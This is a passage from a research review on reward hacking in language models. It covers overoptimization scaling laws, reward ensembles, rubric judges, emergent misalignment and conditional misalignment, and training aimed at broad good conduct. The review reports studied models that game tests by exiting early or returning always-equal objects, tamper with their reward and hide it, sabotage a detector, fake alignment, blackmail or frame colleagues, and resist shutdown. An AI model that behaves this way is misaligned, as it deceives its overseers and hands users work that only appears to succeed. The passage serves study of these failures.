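Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves describe the average gold score well, measured from the starting model's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. At first the gold score rises with the proxy score, because answers with higher proxy scores are better. As $d$ grows, the term with $b$ pulls the gold score down while the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

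With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, choosing the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.90. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by 1.25, but choosing the best of 60,000 raises it by only 1.16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the optimised answers become less and less like those used to train the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In that study, correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

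The averages change smoothly as the sample grows, but results on single questions do not. One prompt in the original experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer that a small, 12-million-parameter proxy picked from samples of increasing size.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
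| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, although the sponge is the right answer. The gold model is itself a proxy trained on people's judgements, and the experiment measures only how far a small reward model departs from a large one. It does not measure the gap between the labels and what people want. In a forum summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao wrote that this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

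### Proxy size, data and drift penalties

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many labels raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same labels four times did not raise it.

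A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. It began with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In Pan's traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks suddenly began exploiting the reward. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so they could easily have missed such a jump.

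RLHF's drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the language model's proxy score but left its gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their curve suggests that collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during training would help more. If this is done in $k$ equal stages and neither coefficient changes between them, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single proxy, three stages would slightly more than double the gain. They did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Fresh labels give the proxy data on the unusual answers that training has begun to produce, but they don't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

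Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove, for a simplified model of selection, that the average gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimising beyond what the data can support doesn't help and may do harm. If $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the predicted square root of a logarithm, although a plain logarithm fitted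 about as well for the smallest proxy.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged their data sets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. This tests breadth of situations for the reward model, while the language model's range of tasks stayed the same. Reward models trained on more prompts also had more labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers only selected and reweighted answers from a fixed language model, so the results may not carry over to one that changes during training.

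### Several reward models at once

One way to broaden the reward is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to do this: take the average, take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Suppose three reward models each score an honest answer 3, but score a misleading answer 2, 2 and 8. The misleading answer wins on the average score, 4 to 3, but loses on the lowest score, 2 to 3. It also loses, 0 to 3, if we subtract half the variance of the scores from the average. But if all three reward models give the misleading answer an 8, it wins under every method.

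This last case is the main finding of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023). When the researchers optimised against one reward model, the score from another model trained on the same data did not improve. Much of what the optimisation had found was therefore peculiar to the first model, which is why an ensemble might help. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately from different random starting points, not just fine-tuned separately. Yet several kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar mistakes.

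A fair test would also compare the ensemble with a single reward model that used the same total computation. On the forum where Gao summarised his results, someone asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would beat one with 100 million. The person who replied guessed that a simple ensemble would do "a lot worse". That guess could be right even if the ensemble beats each of its members. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less computation, such as a single network with several outputs, but reward models that share most of a network probably make more of the same mistakes.

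Other reward models can also be used to detect reward hacking rather than as training targets. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image generators. A generator trained only to produce legible text wrote the requested words on noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. *GARDO* still optimises the one flawed score, but it compares that score with those of two other reward models and applies a drift penalty to images where the first score is suspiciously high. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent the hacking. Because the generator isn't trained on the other two scores, it has less opportunity to learn to exploit those models' weaknesses. The method still fails if all three reward models share the same flaw.

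### Stopping points and worst cases

Some rewards combine scores for different qualities, such as relevance and fluency. Each score may stop being useful at a different point, so maximising their total can push one too far while another still has room to improve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 proposal by Moskovitz and co-authors to set a limit for each score. An experimenter first maximises a score with no drift penalty, scores the results with a gold model, and notes the proxy score at which the gold score is highest, called the *proxy point*. In the real training run, the language model must reach the proxy point while staying as close as possible to its starting behaviour, which the training process enforces by automatically adjusting the weight on the score.

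The method lets a designer use the rise and fall, but it requires gold scores to find each proxy point. That may be worthwhile for a business with a reliable but slow way to check quality. The method offers little protection on a task where nobody has done the slow check, because the curve may peak at a different point.

The method in *Correlated Proxies* penalises a new policy for visiting different situations from the reference policy, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. This method does not require finding a peak. Ordinary drift penalties depend only on how likely each action is, but a small change in steering can take a car somewhere entirely new. Penalising changes in the situations visited gave higher true reward than the usual penalty in every benchmark environment tested.

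This method still trains against one fixed proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation, $r$, with the proxy. They prove that the policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least

$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

$P$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy differs from the reference policy in how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and true gains are both in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 with $\chi^2 = 5$ guarantees a true gain of at least 1.0. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 20$, the bound falls to −0.8, and the policy could be worse than the reference policy.

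In a sense this broadens the reward as far as possible, because training must allow for every objective that fits the evidence. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method across five environments, and more consistent results as the correlation varied. But a designer must know or guess the correlation. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within situations and actions that sometimes occur under the reference policy. If the reference policy never edits a test file, the correlation gives no information about the reward for editing one.

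### Rewards made of written criteria

By 2026 many developers were training language models on *rubrics*, lists of written criteria for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require that the answer name the likely cause, mention a drug interaction and be well organised. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This seems much broader than a single rating, since each answer is checked against many separate requirements.

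*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. The researchers used either a weak or a strong judge for training, and a panel of three more capable models as the gold standard. They measured exploitation as the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge since the last check that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

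On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at the end and was still improving.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they fell into the same categories in nearly the same proportions. Judges accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a claim that was only roughly on topic. The proportions were also similar in medicine and science. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, in which judges give high marks to empty assurances and general safety advice even when the required content is missing. Nobody trained a single model on both subjects to see whether this broader training reduced the exploitation, but since the same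 mistakes occur in both, there is little reason to expect that it would.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward harder to exploit by removing a random selection of rubric criteria at each training step. Many rubrics contain generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A model can learn to satisfy such a criterion by opening every answer with a tidy list, regardless of the answer's content. With dropout, the model cannot rely on any one criterion being present.

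The test questions and rubrics came from a different source from those used in training. Without dropout, a model with 8 billion parameters reached a gold score of 31.2% on medical questions after about 240 steps. That score then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The table compares the two judges' average scores, in per cent, on the test questions late in training.

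| Criteria dropped | Medicine, training judge | Medicine, gold judge | Science, training judge | Science, gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 28.2 | 87.6 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 67.9 | 29.2 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 68.5 | 30.1 | 86.9 | 57.4 |

The medical models' reward on the training questions was about 98% with or without dropout, so the difference did not show up in that reward.

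Dropout helped, especially in science, but mainly by slowing the decline. The peaks were about the same, and in science the gold score still fell by 16 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The smaller differences in medicine could be chance, because each setting was run only once. A gap of nearly 40 points remained in medicine. This is unsurprising, because dropping criteria stops the model from relying on any one of them but does not correct the judge, and the same judge graded every selection of criteria.

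Two further results show that overlap between criteria matters more than their number. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words, dropping each with probability one half removes the requirement only one time in eight. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, gold scores improved further. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most, did worse than the unchanged rubric, with a gold score of 27.0% in medicine. This may be because it concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

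### The same judges without the rubric

A better judge can apply a rubric more accurately but can't supply what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

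The rubrics' contents suggest why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, while the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. People can't list every way an answer might mislead, though they can easily list the facts it should mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, which should help with omissions that someone can find in advance.

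In Yang and colleagues' experiments with rubric dropout, the gold judge also graded answers against rubrics, so we cannot tell from the gold scores whether dropping criteria protects the qualities that no criterion mentions.

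## Experiments in which a narrow training flaw spreads through a general model

The experiments with reward models and rubrics tested language models on the kind of task they had trained on. But a model that can write poems, sort email and edit code may learn bad behaviour on one task and repeat it on the others. Sometimes a model that has learned to exploit one score goes on to exploit different ones. In other cases the result is emergent misalignment, as when a model that has learned to write insecure code starts praising Nazis.

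The models in these experiments were pretrained broadly and then trained on something narrow. None of the experimenters gave the same flawed training to a matched narrow agent, such as a network trained from random weights only to write programs. That network could learn to cheat on tests, but it would be very unlikely to blackmail anyone, because its training would include nothing about people. The experiments can therefore show when a flaw spreads through a general model, but not whether a narrow agent would have done better on the original task.

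### From one exploit to others

In 2024, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and co-authors built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which a bad answer could earn the highest score. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets that rewarded fairly mild faults, such as telling people what they already believed, and evaluated it on the other four. In one evaluation set, the model chose between two solutions to a coding problem that came with three tests, one of them mistaken. The good solution failed the mistaken test, while the other, a list of special cases, passed all three. In another set, the model sorted a person's email and scored a point for hiding a message that accused the model of past wrongdoing.

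Training ran for 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. By the end, it chose the exploit 2.6 times as often on the four test sets as it had at the start. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the coding task. In a separate comparison, models that learned from examples of high-scoring exploits gamed new tasks 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as the best baseline, either an untrained model or one that learned from honest answers.

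The model's written reasoning also changed, referring more often to how its answer would be evaluated and to what the other person believed. Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors suggest that training on several flawed tasks most strengthens the reasoning that is rewarded in all of them. Thinking about the grader is rewarded in all of them, which is what Christiano feared. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a strategy that transfers between tasks, in which a model treats the evaluator as separate from the work. But the experiment did not compare training on four sets with training on one, so it cannot show that variety made the spread worse. The model also never had to discover an exploit, because each one was listed among the answer options.

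The same year, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a longer series of environments, progressing from flattery to more serious ways of deceiving its overseers. They then gave it a chance to tamper with its own reward, a chance it had never had in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

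The experimenters arranged the environments so that each prepared the model for the next, and they made the exploits easy to find. Even so, the final rate was very low, at 0.14%. That rate would still matter for a widely used system, because it amounts to about 1,400 cases in a million tasks.

### Insecure code and harmless cheating

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a much wider spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. They asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and had another language model judge the answers. About 20% were misaligned. The model gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis. Rewording the questions to resemble coding tasks raised the rate to 65%, according to Dubiński, Betley and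 colleagues in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

Two control groups help to explain the result. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Since the insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, the spread seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

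In *School of Reward Hacks* (also 2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues asked whether cheating that harms nobody could have the same effect. They collected about a thousand demonstrations of an assistant gaming small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, by satisfying the stated scoring rule without doing what the user wanted. For comparison, they trained other models on ordinary good answers. GPT-4.1, trained on the gamed answers, went on to game new tasks. It also described setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. Some other models trained on gamed answers learned to cheat without developing this wider misalignment.

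In both experiments, the models imitated answers that someone else had prepared, and every answer in the main data set was bad. A company's training data would normally contain far more good examples than bad ones. Its models would also be more likely to learn an exploit by finding it by chance and being rewarded for it.

### Two explanations for the spread

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain emergent misalignment in terms of the characters a language model learns during pretraining. To predict text well, the model has to predict what many different people and fictional characters would say and do. Later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Rewarding a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

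A calculation with invented numbers shows how a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% chance that the Assistant is well-meaning and a 1% chance that it is malicious, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely to slip a security flaw into someone's program. After one such example, the chance of malice rises to about 9%, and after three, to about 91%. If the user has asked for the flaw, a well-meaning character is just as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the chance stays at 1%, which fits the results of Betley's control group. Gradient training does not perform this calculation, but Marks and colleagues argue that its effects are similar.

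Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger as the model became emergently misaligned. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. The pattern also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They are also unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether an AI system could have goals that do not belong to any character.

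Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine. In principle, a model could fit the medical data perfectly by giving bad advice about medicine alone, but to get that result the researchers had to penalise the model for changing its answers on other subjects. They found that giving bad answers everywhere fitted the data better for a given amount of change to the network, and held up better when they disturbed the network slightly. Training tends to produce this general solution because it is easier to learn.

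These explanations are compatible. Turner and Soligo's result explains why a model doesn't confine the lesson to medicine, and the persona selection model suggests that it learns a different character instead. Only the persona account predicts that adding a request for insecure code should prevent the spread. Both explanations also make broad pretraining part of the cause. A network trained on no text about villains would have no villainous character to select and no general idea of doing harm that training could strengthen. By the same reasoning, the effects of training on good conduct could also spread.

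### Hacking in Anthropic's own coding environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating also spreads when a model learns it through reward. They took a pretrained model and trained it with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding environments, chosen from those Anthropic had used for its commercial models. For example, a program could report success and exit before any test ran, or return an object that counted as equal to every correct answer.

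The experimenters gave the model information about the exploits in advance, in one of two ways. For some versions of the model, they described the exploits in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. For others, they used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which here meant further training on invented articles and blog posts that described the exploits. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever its program passed the tests, whether or not it had cheated, and the model learned to cheat.

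As the cheating became common, the model's behaviour worsened on all six of the experimenters' tests for wider misalignment, although nothing in training had rewarded this. It co-operated with people who had harmful aims. When the experimenters asked about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about appearing aligned while concealing other aims. In one test, it worked through Claude Code on software to help detect reward hacking, and tried to sabotage that software in 12% of attempts.

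The experimenters then gave the model ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-style prompts. This reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the misalignment remained on agentic tests, where the model uses tools and acts over many steps.

The reason is probably the same as in CoinRun. In chat-style training, a model that behaves well only in chats earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere, so training does not reward changing how the model behaves when it uses tools.

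This is the most realistic of the experiments because its environments came from a company's actual training, but it is still artificial in several ways. The experimenters selected vulnerable environments, supplied the exploits, and let the cheating continue long after a company would probably have noticed it. Ordinary coding agents also find exploits, but their training often penalises some of them. Many of the tests also used invented scenarios with unusually clear opportunities to do harm.

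### How reliably cheating spreads

Other researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. They trained the models on programming-contest problems, describing the exploits but telling the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent.

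In the most misaligned of these runs, the misalignment rate averaged about 4% to 6% across the tests. It was higher in some runs where the models had learned about the exploits from synthetic documents. The smaller Olmo model reached 12.8% in one run, mostly because of a test in which it played an assistant at a trading firm. The firm would expand the assistant's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model invented a violation to frame a colleague in 65% of trials. The GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from the documents. In another version that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model became less misaligned.

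Golechha and colleagues also repeated Betley's insecure-code experiment on the larger Olmo model, and misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points. They graded strictly and did not count confused or evasive answers as misaligned. Part of the difference from Anthropic's result may therefore come from the models or the grading rather than from reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, another open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. After learning to cheat on almost every problem, the model scored worse on a combined measure of misalignment that covered deception, co-operation with misuse, blackmail and framing a colleague. Misalignment rose at about the same time as the cheating, as it had at Anthropic. It did not rise in runs where the model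 never learned to cheat.

A group in the MATS research fellowship reported the clearest failure to reproduce the effect. It trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a large and varied set of exploitable software tasks. Unlike Anthropic's model, these models received no information about the exploits beforehand and found them during training. They then cheated more often on new tasks, and GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But training added almost no misalignment on Anthropic's six tests. The group confirmed that both models could become emergently misaligned by imitating bad examples.

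One of the group's explanations is that a model that meets a single exploit everywhere might come to represent itself as a cheater, while a model that needs many different exploits might learn them as separate techniques. If so, training across a broad range of situations would spread the cheating itself but limit its effect on the model's character. The group did not test this by training the same model on one exploit and on many. It also considered other explanations, including that its training was too weak, or that reading about reward hacking beforehand makes the wider spread more likely. A reader of the work mentioned several unpublished attempts that had also failed to produce the wider spread, so published studies may exaggerate how often it happens.

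### Preventing, broadening and permitting

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that three remedies worked, the simplest of which was to stop the model from learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny tested the same idea by repairing the vulnerabilities in their environment, and models trained in the repaired version did not become more misaligned. This is good evidence that the cheating caused the misalignment, and not coding practice or reinforcement learning in general. The result was less clear in the UK experiment, where the smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even with the exploits disabled. Prevention also requires developers to find the exploits before the model does. If they instead penalise cheating with an automated detector, the detector becomes part of the proxy, and training may favour exploits it misses.

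The second remedy was to extend the safety training beyond ordinary chats to a more diverse set of situations. This result most directly favours breadth in the situations where training rewards good behaviour. It worked where chat-only training had failed because a model that behaved well only in chats would now lose reward. The remedy depends on the added situations resembling those in which the model would otherwise misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues already had tests that showed where the problems were, but a company would have to guess which situations to include. Its safety training could contain thousands of varied chats and still miss the situations in which the model misbehaves.

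The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes what cheating implies by telling the model, in the system prompt used during training, that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But the model still learned to cheat. Inoculation limits the spread of bad behaviour without closing the gap between the proxy and the true objective, so users of a coding agent could still receive programs that only appear to work.

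Jose and Stastny reproduced this benefit. Their inoculated models cheated on nearly every task but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in the smaller Olmo model, and models trained with prompts that permitted cheating did worst on two of their tests. A participant in a later discussion of their work conceded that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made these results hard to interpret.

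Developers can inoculate a model during training only if they control that training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach Llama the same message in advance, by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work, as the model defended reward hacking when asked directly and in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

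But when the model then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The two ranges do not overlap, which is the strongest statistical result possible with only four or five runs in each group. Before any reinforcement learning, the documents had also made the model somewhat worse on one test, in which it could use blackmail against a new monitoring system.

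The researchers then created a different set of documents, which claimed that AI systems that hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama had no strong association between the two beforehand. After it was trained on these documents and learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences far more often when answering ethical questions. The documents could therefore create a new association, although the earlier set had not undone an old one. Jose and Stastny think the earlier attempt may have failed because it used too little text, since their documents contained about 200 million words and word fragments, while pretraining can use trillions. A larger or more specific set might succeed, and they tested only one model and one environment.

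### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested several remedies for emergent misalignment and found that, like the repair of Anthropic's model, each could be partial. The treated model could behave well on standard questions but badly on questions that resembled its earlier training. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. None were when the user was bored on a road trip. The table shows this and other results as the percentage of answers that were misaligned.

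| Model and training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Answer formatted as code | Near 0 | 0.4 |
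| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A question framed as class material | Near 0 | 7.1 |

Broadening the training data with ordinary chat mostly taught the model to give misaligned answers only when the cue appeared. The model looked safe on standard questions even when 90% of its examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat. But with 80% ordinary chat, it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when the cue appeared. Training on helpful chats afterwards worked much better in this experiment and left only a small effect.

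This also refines Turner and Soligo's explanation. When all the data are bad, misbehaving everywhere is the easiest solution. Once the data include good answers on other subjects, that solution no longer fits the data, and the model learns to distinguish the two kinds of situation. The cue still triggers misbehaviour on a broad range of subjects. The model trained on fish recipes gave misaligned answers about money and parties as well as food, provided the question mentioned the sea.

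Inoculation can itself create cues that trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved much better without that prompt, but it gave misaligned answers when a new prompt described it as truth-seeking. An untrained model and a model trained on secure code did not react this way.

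In another test, the experimenters mixed 90 harmless-looking answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers when a question used a certain format. Inoculating the models with a training prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role-play reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the experimenters used the same prompt again after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back in many answers. A differently worded training prompt worked better, and only very similar wording then triggered the behaviour.

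Anthropic's model, unlike those in these experiments, learned from its own attempts rather than from answers written by others, and it reasoned in writing before answering. Both differences probably help. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test reused the training prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own responses, against 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on responses that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that misalignment still appeared, especially on agentic tests, when they added permission to cheat to finished examples and trained a model to imitate them.

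Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so they could not say how much conditional misalignment remains in a model trained by Anthropic's method. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75% to 90% reduction without the training prompt. A developer who inoculates a coding agent should also test it with prompts worded like the training prompt, including instructions that forbid exploits, because in some inoculated models an instruction with the opposite meaning also triggered misalignment.

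## Experiments that vary the breadth of alignment training

If training on insecure code can make a model behave badly far outside programming, training on good conduct in one area might improve its behaviour elsewhere. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tested this by adding fairly small amounts of such training to broadly pretrained models. Several of their experiments change only the variety of the training or what it rewards, which makes them the most direct evidence on breadth. But none of them measures how much a more broadly trained model exploits a known flaw deliberately added to the reward.

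### Fifteen traits in twelve subjects

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations that OpenAI built around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, planning for what could go wrong, and applying standards that would still seem fair if the people involved swapped places. A language model wrote each conversation by combining a trait with one of twelve subjects, such as medicine, law, engineering or creative writing.

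Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require updating their firmware while most of them are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan that would work. An answer that suggests the update should limit it to a few robots on their chargers, set conditions for stopping, and state the remaining risk.

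The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline received OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement-learning tasks. The trait-trained model received the same mix, but with 5% of it replaced by the new conversations. The trait-trained model scored 0.607 on fresh conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the baseline, so it had learned what the training rewarded.

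They then tested both models on 53 independently built evaluations, covering deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three losses were statistically significant.

The trait-trained model also did at least as well on tests of ability. It gained 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on a software-engineering benchmark. This is surprising because the conversations replaced ordinary training tasks. Habits such as checking one's assumptions may help with hard problems in general. But two training runs can also differ by a few points by chance, and the published error bars don't account for this because they reflect only variation between test questions.

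The approach has a precedent in *constitutional AI*, a method in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) tested replacing a handwritten list of bad traits with one short principle, "do what's best for humanity". According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary, the general principle's effects partly extended beyond the traits on the list. Kundu's comparison varied how general the instruction was, while OpenAI's experiments varied the reward and the subjects.

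### The reward mattered more than the range of subjects

To test how far the benefits generalised, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, again with rewards for good conduct. They tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points. The table shows four of the results, where higher scores are better.

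| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The difference on general misalignment could easily be due to chance. The largest gain is on coding tasks that no honest program can pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. Surprisingly, training on conversations about health affected cheating on these tasks. A model whose training conversations excluded health and science also improved on health evaluations, so the transfer worked in both directions.

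In another control, the researchers kept the conversations in all twelve subjects but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the fifteen traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

Together, these controls suggest that what the training rewarded mattered more than the range of topics. Training on one subject with a reward for good conduct produced a broad benefit, while training on twelve subjects with an ordinary reward produced no measurable benefit. The persona selection model predicts this, because rewarding honesty about medicine should make the Assistant a more honest character in general.

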